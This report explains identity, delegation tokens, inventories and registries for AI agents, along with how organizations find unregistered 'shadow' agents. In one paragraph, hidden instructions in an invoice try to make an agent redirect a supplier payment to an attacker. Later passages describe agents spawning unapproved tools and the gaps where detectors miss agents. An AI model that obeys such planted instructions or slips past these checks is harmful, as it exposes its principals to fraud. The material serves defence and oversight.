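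Priya signs in and gets token A. The agent sends token A to the authorization server along with its own workload certificate. The server checks that Priya may delegate this work and that this agent may do it, then returns token B. When the agent finds an invoice with unfamiliar bank details, it starts a subagent to compare them with the supplier's record. The subagent has its own certificate, which it presents with token B to get token C. The accounting system receives token C, checks it and logs the names of Priya, the agent and the subagent.

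If the invoice contains hidden instructions to change the supplier's bank account and the subagent tries to follow them, the accounting system blocks the change because token C permits only reading. The log shows that subagent 4412-3 made the attempt, that run 4412 started it and that Priya asked for the work, so the company can stop only that run. But if the subagent includes the hidden instructions in its report, the main agent might draft a payment to the attacker, which token B would permit.

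The Token Exchange standard doesn't require each new token to permit less than the last, so the company has to set that rule in its authorization server. NIST mentions work on "transaction tokens", which would pass the context of a request along a chain of people and agents and help to narrow permissions at each step. *NIST NCCoE Public Comment*, a response to NIST's concept paper from the small developer GrokingClaw, describes software that already narrows permissions along the chain. Token Exchange also treats earlier links in the chain as background information, so the accounting system is supposed to base its decision on Priya and the subagent, and to use the main agent's name only for the record.

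The chain also breaks if anyone skips a step. If the invoice agent handed token B to its subagent, the log would show the main agent doing everything. WorkOS, which sells login software, warns that the problems start when one agent starts a second that calls a third, and that companies relying on long chains should expect to be pioneers. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes that delegation gets harder still when the next agent belongs to another company. That company's services would have to trust the manufacturer's authorization server or issue their own tokens. According to Flanagan, the same IETF meeting included an exploratory session on tracing delegation between agents.

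Even a complete chain can't show that the agents are still doing what Priya asked. A commenter on NIST's post observed that the work can drift from the original intent even when every identity is known and every authorization is valid.

### What is lost with a borrowed login

If Priya gave the agent her own password, which would be quicker, the log would no longer separate her actions from the agent's. If the agent then downloaded the whole supplier list, she couldn't prove that she hadn't done it herself. NIST stresses that financial transactions and the sharing of health information depend on non-repudiation, meaning that someone who did something can't plausibly deny it later. Another reader of NIST's post, from the software company Atsign, argued that a log should show that Alice's agent acted on Alice's authority, rather than that Alice acted.

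The agent would also gain all of Priya's permissions. Token C lets a subagent read one supplier's record for five minutes, but Priya's password might also open the payroll system for as long as it stayed valid. The company could no longer use the login to stop only the agent, because changing the password would lock out Priya and every other agent she had given it to.

People share logins with agents anyway because it is easy. NIST considers the problem harder for consumer services than for employers, because a shop has little control over its customers' agents and may not be able to tell them from people. The FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, is looking at ways to issue agents credentials tied to their users, but this work is at an early stage. NIST concludes that the secure method also has to be the easy one, or people will keep sharing passwords.

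Asking the user to approve every step isn't a good substitute. NIST compares it to attacks in which criminals send a victim repeated login prompts until the victim approves one to make them stop. A user whose agent keeps asking for permission may likewise start clicking "allow" without reading.

### Should an agent's identity be permanent?

In a February 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) proposed to build working examples with commercial products and existing standards, then publish a practical guide. It planned to cover agents that companies use for office work, security and software development, and to leave external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. The project would therefore help the manufacturer tell its own agents apart, but it wouldn't help the forum in Chan and colleagues' shutdown scenario.

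The paper's question of whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or last only for a task involves a trade-off. A fixed identity can accumulate a history, so a bank could learn that an agent had caused trouble before. It also makes the agent easier to track, and if the same credential proves the identity for years, anyone who steals it can use it for years. A new identity for every task limits both problems, but then every agent appears to have a clean record unless somebody records which identities belong to the same agent.

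A company can avoid much of this trade-off by separating the identifier from the credential. The invoice agent could keep one identifier for as long as the company uses it, get a second identifier for each run, and prove both with tokens that last a few minutes. This is compatible with NIST's August 2026 post, which warns that some people who run short-lived agents don't realize the credentials should be short-lived too, but does not settle how long an identity should last.

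The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NIST's August post draws on these responses and other discussions with industry to identify five common bad practices: sharing credentials, using keys that don't expire, granting overly broad access, running agents under local user accounts and relying too much on human approval. NIST also reports that businesses and identity vendors agree that agents need their own identities. However, the post gives no tally of opinions, and some respondents have a commercial interest in the answer. One is SpruceID, which builds digital identity software and submitted *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026).

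A separate NIST request for information, on agent security, drew similar responses. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Twilio and GoDaddy among the companies that want unique, verifiable identities for agents. It found a consensus that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are a good foundation but incomplete for agents. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, was more cautious. Its response described a gap between the detailed results people expect from identity systems and what organizations have put in place.

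The NCCoE project was still in planning in November 2026. Its web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which uses "SI" for "super intelligence", lists a draft project description as a future step. The center has published a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback continuously, without deadlines. In October it followed the August post with a second one, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the government had no unified system for establishing the identity of its own AI agents across agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

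### The AGTP draft

Hood (2026), in *AGTP Identifier Chain*, answers NIST's question by proposing that the agent's main identifier be permanent. The document is one person's Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the IETF. It has no formal standing as a standard, and the June 2026 version was due to expire on December 3.

Under Hood's proposal, every agent begins with a signed document called an Agent Genesis, which includes the identifier of the agent's owner. A hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, converts this document into the Agent-ID:

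agent_id = sha256(canonical_json(agent_genesis))

The Agent-ID is a string of 64 characters computed from the Genesis document. Changing even one letter of the document would produce a different string, so nobody can replace the owner's name and keep the same Agent-ID. If the agent changes owner, it gets a new Genesis and a new Agent-ID. If an administrator revokes the agent, the registry marks it as revoked and never gives its identifier to another agent.

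Hood adds separate identifiers for the session, the task, the request, the response, the action and the decision that authorized the action. A signed record links these identifiers, and its hash, the Audit-ID, goes into the agent's next record, so the records form a chain. If the invoice agent made 50 payments and someone deleted the record of the 20th, the 21st would refer to a record that no longer existed. Hood's rules treat such a gap as evidence of forgery or omission. The newest records are less protected, because someone who deleted the last five would leave no gap unless another party had kept one of their Audit-IDs.

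The scheme makes records hard to alter but can't ensure that they're true. It also depends on services following the protocol and refusing requests from agents whose Agent-ID they can't look up.

### Privacy and political control

Hood's draft requires agents to send the Owner-ID with every request. Services must be able to look up the owner's legal identity from this ID, which may be a national identity number where the law allows. This would help investigators, but it would also help anyone who wanted to monitor the owner.

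Agents can reveal more about a person than web browsing does. Flanagan compares visiting several airline websites with asking an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets the user to a job interview without their employer finding out. No single company in that transaction needs all this information, but if they all receive the same identifier, they could combine their records to reconstruct it.

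Chan and colleagues note that even if an identifier omits the user's name, the times and details of the agent's activities, such as those in an incident report, can reveal who the user is. Companies may also want to attach more and more information to identifiers, for example because certain patterns of activity appear to predict fraud. They could then rank users and refuse service to people who have done nothing wrong. Advertisers and political campaigns could try to influence particular agents, and through them their users' purchases and votes.

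One reply is selective disclosure, which means showing each party only what it needs. If an ID includes the user's legal identity, perhaps only a government authority should be able to read that part. If an agent's instructions contain private details, the deployer could confirm that it had found no signs of an attack in them without revealing the text. Flanagan notes that a service can often check that an agent has the authority to do something without knowing who granted it. However, selective disclosure can't prevent an authorized recipient from passing the information on.

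Deployers could also give each service a different identifier for the same agent. OpenID Connect, a login standard based on OAuth, already offers this option for human users. A forum and a shop could then no longer match their records by comparing identifiers. The shutdown scenario would still work, because both would send their complaints to the deployer, which would know that the two identifiers belonged to one agent. However, the shop couldn't look up complaints from the forum before deciding whether to serve the agent, unless the deployer shared them.

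This makes the deployer's records more valuable to attackers and governments. Chan and colleagues warn that an attacker could steal a database that links IDs to user accounts, or that an overreaching government could force a deployer to reveal who is behind particular agents. Technical measures are a weak defense against a government with legal power over the deployer. Deleting records early helps, but it also limits investigations. A deployer that erases those links after 30 days can't expose a dissident a year later or help the police trace a year-old scam.

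Chan and colleagues would therefore limit IDs to cases where an agent can do serious harm, such as making large payments or contacting people by telephone. Even then, they recommend only limited experiments, in which services restrict how many requests an agent can make without an ID but don't block it. For example, a bank might limit how many large payments the manufacturer's invoice agent could request without an ID, while a train timetable service wouldn't need to ask for one.

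That limit may not last if services come to prefer agents with IDs. Chan and colleagues describe a possible future in which most online activity is between AI systems that can verify one another, and users whose agents have no IDs are at a severe disadvantage. People would then have little real choice about using IDs, and a government that wanted to monitor them through their agents would not need a law requiring IDs.

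## What do agent inventories and registries record, and who keeps them?

By checking the invoice agent's identifier, the bank learns that the identifier is genuine and who signed it. To learn what the agent is for, who is responsible for it or how to stop it, someone has to look the identifier up in a list. Several different kinds of list are called "registries".

### Inventories, directories and official registers

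Security staff use their organization's inventory to see which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. Almost all the practitioners who took part in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) considered such a list necessary for explaining what agents do. "You have to start with a catalog, because the rest is very complex," one said. But an inventory doesn't help with agents that nobody has entered in it.

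A directory helps agents and developers find other agents or tools. If the manufacturer's purchasing agent needs to deal with a customs broker's agent, a directory can supply that agent's address, its claimed skills and the kind of login it accepts. It usually won't show who at the customs broker can switch the agent off. The invoice agent may not be in any directory, because it works only for the manufacturer and outsiders don't need to find it.

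Public authorities use official registers to find out who is responsible for a system. A regulator could use one to find the company responsible for an agent, but an entry that describes a product wouldn't show which running copy of the agent sent a payment.

Product names obscure these differences. Microsoft's "agent registry" is an inventory of the agents in a customer's organization. AWS Agent Registry is also a catalog of an organization's agents and tools, according to AiSeek's *AWS Agent Registry launches in GovCloud US‑West* (2026). The Model Context Protocol's MCP Registry is a public directory of the servers that supply tools to agents, and it doesn't record which agents a company runs.

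### A complete record for the invoice agent

Someone who has never heard of the invoice agent should be able to stop it with the help of its inventory record. A complete record might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Identifier | manufacturer/finance/invoice-agent; each run adds its own number, such as 4412 |
| Status | Active; last run today at 1:52 |
| Accountable owner | Head of accounts payable, with a deputy and phone numbers for both |
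| Purpose | Match invoices to suppliers, draft payments and pay small invoices |
| Model and version | The provider, the exact version and the date of the last change |
| Tools | Invoice mailbox, accounting system and bank connection |
| Credentials | Its own short-lived tokens for the accounting system; a bank key on the tool server, shared with the refund and travel expense agents |
| Data reached | Invoices, supplier bank details and payment history |
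| Parent | The invoice-agent configuration; new email in the mailbox starts each run |
| Review date | March 1, and whenever someone adds a tool |
| How to stop it | Pause the mailbox trigger, end current runs, revoke the agent's tokens and block its requests at the tool server |

Suppose the bank confirms at 2:00 that a payment went to an unknown account. The person on call first needs the identifier to find the agent in the logs and control panels, and the instructions to stop it. The credentials entry shows that other agents share the bank key, and the parent entry shows that any new email will start another run. If the person on call isn't sure that stopping the agent is worth the disruption, they can call one of the listed phone numbers to reach someone who can decide.

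The tools and data entries come next, since they show where else to look for damage. The model version and review date can wait for the investigation. The record should name each credential but not store it, so that someone who breaks into the inventory doesn't get every agent's credentials.

An administrator can also use the parent field to find every agent that came from a given parent. Microsoft says that in its system, an administrator can open a blueprint, the template for agent identities, and see every identity created from it. If the template is at fault, that list shows which agents to suspend.

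Software can't reliably check registry entries written as free text. *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a record with machine-readable fields for permissions, dependencies and status. A program could then flag an agent that has more access than its job requires before anyone uses it.

### Who answers for an agent

Microsoft warns that without a named sponsor and owner, nobody is accountable when an agent misbehaves or needs to be suspended. If the owner field contains only "Finance", the person on call still won't know whom to phone.

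In Entra, an agent's sponsor decides whether the company still needs it, while an owner is a technical administrator who manages its settings and credentials. Microsoft requires a sponsor for every new agent identity, but an owner is optional. Either can disable the agent, although the documentation is inconsistent about whether a sponsor can re-enable it. In an incident, the sponsor may judge whether the agent's behavior is expected and authorize a suspension. Entra also has managers, who can request access for an agent's user account but can't disable the agent.

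Every agent must have a named sponsor, but that person may know little about the agent. If an employee creates an agent through an application and names no sponsor, the employee becomes the sponsor by default. A company can also name a group, which gives every member a sponsor's rights. This helps when someone is on vacation, but each member may assume that another is paying attention.

Microsoft now offers workflows that automatically transfer an agent's sponsorship when its sponsor changes jobs or leaves, which should reduce the number of orphaned agents. But the new sponsor may never have heard of the agent, so a transfer is a good time for a review.

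### Five designs and how they stand

*Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares the architectures of five designs for listing agents or their tools but does not test them. The researchers' own teams are building two of the five, AGNTCY and NANDA.

| Design | Who keeps the list | How someone finds an entry | What supports the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
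| MCP Registry | One group of maintainers | Search a central list | Publisher's control of a GitHub account or web domain |
| A2A agent cards | Each operator | Fetch a file from a standard address on the operator's website | The website's secure connection |
| AGNTCY | Many linked directories | Search by skill | A signature and a hash of the record |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | Each customer, on Microsoft's service | Use the administrator's portal | Microsoft's login system |
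| NANDA | Linked indexes, with the details elsewhere | Follow a short index entry to a fuller description | Signed statements that the issuer can revoke |

A2A, or Agent2Agent, is a Google protocol that lets agents from different companies work together. Each agent has an agent card, a small file that lists its address, its skills and the login methods it accepts. The card is easy to publish, but outsiders must already know the operator's website to find it, and the operator can change or delete it at any time.

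AGNTCY names each record by its hash, as Hood's draft does with agents. Any directory can host an identical copy, so a record can survive the failure of one directory, but copies of a bad record may also remain after one directory deletes it.

NANDA's index keeps only a signed pointer of up to 120 bytes for each agent. The pointer leads to a description that the operator can update without changing the index. Third parties can sign claims in the description, such as a safety certification, and withdraw them later. Singh and colleagues put the delay for a withdrawal at under a second, whereas a change to an A2A card takes effect only when someone fetches the card again. Withdrawing a claim may lead other agents to avoid the agent, but it doesn't stop the agent from running.

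Microsoft's design has changed the most since the survey. Singh and colleagues could not assess it in detail because too little documentation was available. Entra Agent ID is now generally available, and Microsoft has moved the full inventory to a separate product, Agent 365. The Entra portal shows only agents with an Entra identity, so an administrator who looks only there will miss agents without one. Microsoft (2026) reports that organizations registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 between May and November 2026, though some of these may no longer be in use.

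Model Context Protocol (2025), the project behind the standard, opened the MCP Registry as a preview in September 2025. In July 2026, the project's *The MCP Registry* still labelled it a preview and warned that data resets were possible, so an investigator couldn't count on it as a permanent record.

Singh and colleagues announced a first deployment of NANDA at MIT, with AGNTCY's search to follow, and a plan to host the index at 15 universities. *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (Wang, Raskar and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company might use the index, but its main example is an imagined sales team.

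All these directories depend heavily on what operators claim about their agents. Pautsch and colleagues tested this with eight running agents and 24 requests, each written so that several agents seemed suitable but one was best. Searching the agents' descriptions took about half a second and ranked the best agent first 83% of the time. When the system also interviewed the leading candidates, it took 101 seconds and ranked the best agent first 74% of the time, although that agent was more often in the top three. Some agents misrepresented what they could do, so ranking agents by their own descriptions or answers may reward exaggeration.

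*Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed a wider set of standards and found them better at locating and verifying agents than at enforcing policies or managing their retirement.

### Domain names and blockchains

Some proposals would use the domain name system, which already translates website names into network addresses, instead of creating a new directory. *AID is now an IETF Internet-Draft* (Nemethi, 2026) describes one called Agent Identity Discovery. Its developers asked the body that manages internet names to reserve the label "_agent", so that programs would know where to look under a company's domain for its agents. Pautsch and colleagues describe the Agent Name Service, a proposed directory that works similarly.

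This approach lets each company manage its own entries, but domain names are a weak basis for a permanent record. Drake (2026), in *Agent Identity Registry System*, points out that companies only lease their domains, which can expire and pass to someone else. If the manufacturer let its domain lapse, a stranger could buy it and publish agents under the old name.

A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers keep in agreement, so no single keeper can easily change it. ERC-8004 is a draft standard for recording agents on Ethereum, a large public blockchain. Singh and colleagues suggest that AGNTCY could use it to store fingerprints of its signatures, which would reduce its reliance on a partly centralized signing service. Another proposal, ETHOS, would put the registry itself on a blockchain, along with compliance documents and a way to settle disputes. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle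 Management in Healthcare* lists heavy coordination and barriers to adoption among ETHOS's weaknesses. A blockchain, like the chained records in Hood's draft, also protects false entries from being changed.

### Registration before release

The finance team connected the invoice agent to the bank, and the connection would have worked even if nobody had updated the inventory. The old record would have described an agent that only drafts payments, so the person on call might have ruled the agent out as the cause. Any list that staff update after a change can go stale in this way.

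Kang and Wang (2026), in *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle*, reverse the order. In their design, developers register an agent before anyone evaluates it, and its status in the registry then determines how others can use it:

1. A draft agent is for development only. Other agents can't find it, and it does no real work.
2. An approved agent has passed a set of tests, including at least 90% for correctness and no more than 5% harmful responses. It can begin a limited trial.
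3. A published agent has kept passing the tests, and a person has signed off on its release. Other agents can find it and give it work.
4. A deprecated agent has declined in quality, gone too long without a test or been replaced by a newer version. Anyone still using it gets a warning.
5. A retired agent no longer appears in searches or receives work. The registry keeps its test history for auditors.

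The system retests any published agent that has gone more than seven days without a test, and demotes it if it fails. After a data breach or other critical failure, the system moves the agent straight back to draft.

Kang and Wang built this on AWS with six human-resources agents, which ran on three models in two hosting arrangements. They gave each agent five prompts and had its tools return invented data. Four agents reached published status. The two that ran on Amazon's Nova Pro stayed at approved because the model scored 0.22 for helpfulness in longer conversations, below the minimum of 0.70. One of these two arguably shouldn't have been approved, because it scored 0.80 for correctness in the first round. The stated minimum was 0.90, but the results list it as a pass.

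Kang and Wang tested the later stages less. They only simulated a demotion, and they backdated the agents' records to test the seven-day rule. Their trial shows that a registry can store test results and use them to promote agents, but not that it can take a failing agent out of service. Regular testing cost $2.10 per agent per month, compared with $84 for 10,000 interactions on the most expensive model. Using more than five prompts per test would cost more.

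The design works mainly by controlling which agents other agents can find. That would have little effect on the invoice agent, which gets its work from a mailbox. The manufacturer could give the registry more control by having its authorization server issue tokens only to agents with published status. Demoting the invoice agent would then end its access to the accounting system once its last token expired, but not its access to the bank, because the tool server holds the key to the bank.

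The registry would also not have recorded the new bank connection unless the company treated an agent with a new tool as a new version. In the procedure Kang and Wang describe for new models, the new version gets its own record, linked to the old one, and starts again as a draft. Applying the same procedure to new tools would have required a review before the agent could make its first payment.

Even a strict gate covers only the systems connected to it. An employee can still run an agent on another cloud service, and finding that agent requires a search that doesn't depend on registration. AWS announced a preview of a service for such searches in December 2026, according to AiSeek's *AWS Opens a Gated Preview of Continuum for Agents Across Four Regions* (2026).

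### The power of a registry keeper

When agents need a registry entry to work, whoever keeps the registry can stop them, even by accident. On May 1, 2026, Microsoft told customers that it would begin retiring an older registration interface on June 15. Agents registered only through that interface would stop working unless someone registered them again, according to Microsoft's *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* (2026). Agents made with Microsoft's own tools were exempt. A company that had built its own agents and overlooked the notice could therefore have lost them.

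Registry keepers can also remove entries deliberately. Microsoft lets a customer's administrators block or delete agents from the Agent 365 registry, which is useful in an emergency. The maintainers of the MCP Registry can remove servers that contain malicious code or impersonate other services. According to *Model Context Protocol Registry*, companies can restrict GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to the servers on a chosen registry. If that registry copies its entries from the public MCP Registry, a mistaken removal there could take a tool away from developers at many companies.

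In the "left-pad" incident, the removal of one trivial package from npm, a registry of JavaScript code, disrupted thousands of projects. Pautsch and colleagues cite this incident and warn that agents could face the same problem if many depend on one base agent.

Singh and colleagues favor decentralized designs because a central registry is a single point of failure and can lock customers in to one vendor. But they call the lack of interoperability between registries the critical gap. If one registry revokes a malicious agent and another keeps listing it, the agent can keep getting tasks. Copies of a registry can also be out of date, and Pautsch and colleagues want limits on how long copies may take to reflect a revocation.

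Drake's draft is meant to combine a single list with limits on whoever keeps it. It is one person's proposal, with no more official standing than Hood's. One registry operator would maintain the records, while competing companies, called registrars, would enroll agents and issue their credentials. Web domains are managed in a similar way. A separate governing body would accredit the registrars and could replace the operator, using a backup copy of the data.

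In May 2026, Drake proposed a looser system that allowed several registry operators and let any company with a web domain run its own registry. The October version allows only one operator. At its higher assurance levels, each identity depends on a physical security chip or token, and a second registry would let someone reuse one to get a second identity.

To limit the registry operator's power, Drake gives nobody the authority to revoke or erase an identity. An agent whose registrar shuts down can move to another and keep its identifier. This protects agents from a hostile or careless keeper, but it also prevents anyone from using the registry to stop a harmful agent. Services would have to decide for themselves whether to refuse it. The May version had an optional field for the contact details of agents' operators, but the October draft bars those details from the central record, so services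 couldn't use the registry to find out whom to contact.

A single inventory keeper is easiest to justify inside one company, which already has authority over its own agents and bears the consequences of its mistakes. The manufacturer should have one inventory, and its security team should be able to suspend any agent in it. Between companies, it is safer to separate the power to list an agent from the power to stop it. The operator of a public registry could warn the bank about the invoice agent, and the bank could then refuse the agent's payments, while the manufacturer kept control of the agent.

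A wrong entry could still harm the manufacturer. If a registry wrongly marked the invoice agent as revoked, the manufacturer would need to find out who made the decision and get it reversed before its payments to suppliers were overdue. Pautsch and colleagues suggest a permanent log of the time and reason for every change of status, and a board to settle disputes, but they have not tested either with real publishers.

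## How many agents run unregistered inside organizations, and how are they found?

When someone sets up an agent without registering it, the inventory has no record of who owns it or how to stop it. Many organizations have found such agents, but nobody has a reliable count. Most published figures come from companies that sell tools for finding agents, and the figures often mix agents with chatbots, browser extensions and ordinary automations.

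### How shadow agents arise

Employees usually create shadow agents to save time. At the manufacturer, a sales manager might use a no-code tool, which builds software from menus, to make an agent that answers distributors' emails. A department head might switch on an agent that a vendor has added to software the company already uses. A developer might write a script of a few dozen lines that calls a model with a personal API key and runs the commands the model returns. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes similar routes and notes that building a new workflow can feel like assembling a shortcut.

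None of these people needs the IT department's help. Sometimes an employee only has to click "Allow" on a consent screen to give a new tool access to files or a calendar, according to The Next Web's *Shadow AI is already inside your company*.

In March 2026, Okta commissioned a survey of 492 office workers for its report *AI Agents at Work 2026*. Fifty-two percent said they had used an AI tool at work without explicit approval. Their most common reason was that their own accounts were easier to use (80%), and 57% said the approval process was too slow or difficult. Only 6% said they hadn't known they needed approval.

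Agents can also create software that nobody approved, such as a scheduled script or a tool server, and some of it may itself be an agent. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, model how such software could accumulate. Suppose a company retires 5% of its unapproved tools each month, a tenth of the tools are agents, and each agent creates one new tool a month. The total grows by 5% a month and doubles in about 14 months, even if employees create no tools.

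In general, the number of tools grows exponentially when σφ > δ, where φ is the share of tools that are agents, σ is the number of new tools each agent creates per month, and δ is the share of tools that the company retires per month. If the company in the example retired 15% a month instead of 5%, the growth would stop. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ, so the model can't show whether runaway growth is happening anywhere.

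### How agents outlive their owners

A company can also lose track of an agent it once approved. The Next Web gives the example of an employee who connects an agent for a three-month project and moves to another department six months after the project ends. The orphaned agent keeps running.

An agent's access may depend on a consent grant, an API key or a service account (an account for software rather than a person). When an employee leaves, the company closes their own account, but these other credentials may keep working. Ofer Klein, chief executive of Reco, which sells security software for agents, told The Next Web that Reco commonly finds orphaned agents when it first examines a customer's systems.

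Software platforms can find some ownerless agents automatically. The Microsoft 365 admin center lists them, and Microsoft's *Admins can manage ownerless Copilot agents with new lifecycle controls* (2025) announced ways to review, block or delete agents that departed employees had created. Administrators can also assign a new owner, but Microsoft supports this for shared agents only if they were built with Agent Builder or Copilot Studio. Deleting an agent is irreversible, and it removes the agent from the inventory and deletes its files, which investigators may later need.

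A search for blank owner fields will miss some orphaned agents, because an agent can be orphaned while its record still names an owner. Microsoft notes that this can happen when the owner changes roles. FSI-AgentGov's *Control 3.6*, part of a community framework for governing agents on Microsoft's platforms, lists five ways an agent can lose its accountable person, and a blank owner field is only one of them.

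### What the published figures count

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026 and found that 82% had discovered a previously unknown agent in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. Even so, 68% were highly confident in their visibility into agents. Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, while the alliance's analysts interpreted the answers.

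Four other vendors, all of which sell products for discovering or controlling agents, have published or commissioned figures. These appear in Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, Nokod's *The Invisible Enterprise AI Jungle* (2026), Reco's *The State of Agent Security 2026*, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), which the security company Zenity commissioned.

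| Source | Data | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals | AI agents and autonomous workflows | 82% had found an unknown one in the past year |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Zenity | Survey of organizations | Unsanctioned AI agents | 54% reported between 1 and 100 |
| Okta, June 2026 | 306 security executives | Confidence in finding agents | 47% were confident they could identify all their agents |
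| Okta, March 2026 | 492 office workers | AI tools of any kind | 52% had used one without approval |
| Nokod | 200 security chiefs | Apps, agents and automations built by business users | Security teams could see 44% |
| Reco | Data from its own monitoring software | AI tools | 414 unsanctioned tools per 1,000 employees at small and mid-size companies |

Eighty-two percent of respondents reported that their organization had discovered an unknown agent during the year. The alliance's press release states that these organizations "have" unknown agents, but they may have since registered or shut down the ones they found. Simko (2026) writes in *Autonomous, But Not Controlled*, an article for Token Security, that the discovery could be an "AI agent or autonomous workflow" that someone had created without the knowledge of the security, IT or governance teams. Some respondents may therefore have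 counted a nightly script that used no AI model.

Of the respondents, 68% claimed high visibility and 82% had found an unknown agent, so at least half did both. The alliance interprets this as misplaced confidence, which may be true of many organizations. But a team that searches well will also find more unknown agents than a team that never looks.

Nokod's 44% has a different problem, which is that it depends on security chiefs' guesses about how many of these tools they can't see. They can't know what share they see without knowing the total.

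Reco's data don't rely on such guesses because they come from software that observes which tools employees connect. At Reco's rate, a company with 200 employees would have about 83 unsanctioned AI tools. It might have far fewer agents, since SC Media reports that Reco's "AI tools" include browser extensions and MCP servers. According to SecurityBrief UK, the data cover large enterprises in finance, health care, retail and consumer businesses, as well as smaller companies. But companies that use Reco's software may differ from those that never looked for such a product.

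The wording of a question can greatly change the answer. Okta's March survey also included 292 executives, 90% of whom were confident in their organization's visibility into AI tools. In June, only 47% of security executives were confident that they could identify every agent. The groups were different, but claiming a good general view is also easier than claiming a complete list. The March survey's question about agents listed Microsoft Copilot and GitHub Copilot as examples, which many people use mainly as assistants.

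In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, 58% of organizations estimated that they had 1 to 100 agents. The Alliance acknowledged that the answers reflected confusion over what counts as an autonomous agent.

The incident figures differ in similar ways. In the Token Security survey, 65% of respondents reported an incident involving an agent or autonomous workflow in the past year. Simko specifies that this meant actual security incidents, not near misses. Of those respondents, 61% (about 40% of the whole sample) reported that sensitive data had been exposed or mishandled. In the Zenity survey, 47% of organizations reported a security incident involving an agent. Okta's March figure was 58%, but executives could include close calls and AI-related security issues that involved no agent. Reco's and Nokod's main figures don't measure incidents.

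None of the incident figures shows how often shadow agents were responsible. An approved agent with too much access can also leak data.

The surveys offer some evidence that orphaned agents are common. In the Token Security survey, reported in Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), only 21% of organizations had a formal process for decommissioning agents, and 19% were highly confident that they fully retired them. In the Zenity survey, only 15% said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner.

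### Independent counts

Researchers without a product to sell have not measured how many agents run unregistered. Canale and Soulis conclude that the prevalence of shadow agents is still unmeasured, and they propose a field study. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) gathered 306 survey responses and 20 in-depth interviews, but studied agents the participants already knew about.

The best independent evidence concerns AI use in general. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, with 48,000 respondents worldwide, in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. They also cite a systematic review of 107 studies of shadow IT (technology used without the IT department's approval), which concluded that technology chiefs vastly underestimate how much of it their organizations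 have.

Shadow agents are therefore probably common in large organizations, but none of these sources supports an estimate of how many a typical company has.

### What each search can find

A company has to look for its own shadow agents in several places, because each place reveals only some of them.

| Where to look | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Access grants in business software | Outside tools that employees have allowed to read mail, files or customer records | Built-in agents, and agents that use a person's password |
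| Agent lists on software platforms | Agents built on that platform, and those without owners | Agents built anywhere else |
| Cloud and identity logs | Active keys and service accounts, and the systems they reach | Agents that look like the employee whose login they use |
| Network traffic | Connections to known model providers | Models on the employee's own computer, and laptops away from the office network |
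| Scans of employees' computers | Installed agents, running programs and settings files | Agents in the cloud or on personal devices, and very short runs |
| Spending records | Subscriptions and bills for model use | Free tools, features in existing licenses and personal payments |

At the manufacturer, a review of access grants would probably find the sales manager's email agent if it runs on an outside service. The agent that the vendor added needs no new grant, so an administrator would have to look for it in the vendor's settings. The developer's script appears in neither place, but a scan of the developer's laptop or a search of the network logs might find it.

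Spending records are easy to search, and a monthly bill from a model provider is a good reason to check what is being bought. But free tools leave no bill, and in the Melbourne and KPMG study, 70% of employees who regularly used AI at work used free public tools, while 42% used tools their employer provided. The developer's personal key would also leave no bill for the organization to find unless the developer claimed the expense.

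Network logs may show that a laptop connected to a model provider, but not which program made the connection. An approved assistant and a developer's script can look identical if they call the same provider. The script could also reach the model through a reseller whose name the security team doesn't recognize. Canale and Soulis note that Microsoft's network discovery tool can't discover applications missing from its catalog of more than 31,000.

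Scans of employees' computers can connect the traffic to a particular program and user. The simplest scans look for the names of known products, so they miss home-made scripts. A scan could instead look for behavior typical of agents, such as keeping an internet connection open and running commands. Canale and Soulis tested two rules of this kind on 12 simulated agents and nine ordinary programs. One rule caught nine of the agents and the other caught 10, but each also flagged four of the ordinary programs. A routine software installer, for example, also downloads files and runs commands.

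Their own free tool, Agent Detector, also checks whether a program is connected to a known AI service. It caught all 12 agents in most of the five test runs and flagged none of the ordinary programs. The test conditions were favorable because everything ran on one laptop, each scan came within seconds of the agent starting, and the developers had already used the same tests to correct earlier versions.

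Agent Detector is meant to run once an hour, but a scan can miss agents that connect only briefly. Canale and Soulis scanned one such agent 40 times at random intervals and detected it 15 times. If each hourly scan had the same chance of success, eight scans would have about a 98% chance of detecting an agent that worked all day. The detector would miss a script that ran for five seconds between scans, as it did in their tests. It also missed an agent inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer within the laptop) and an agent that reached its model through an unknown intermediary.

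Some providers share internet addresses with unrelated websites. The detector could recognize connections to these providers only while the laptop had the lookup of the provider's name cached, which was for at most five minutes. An agent that held one connection open for hours could therefore be harder to identify than one that kept reconnecting.

### Estimating how many agents remain

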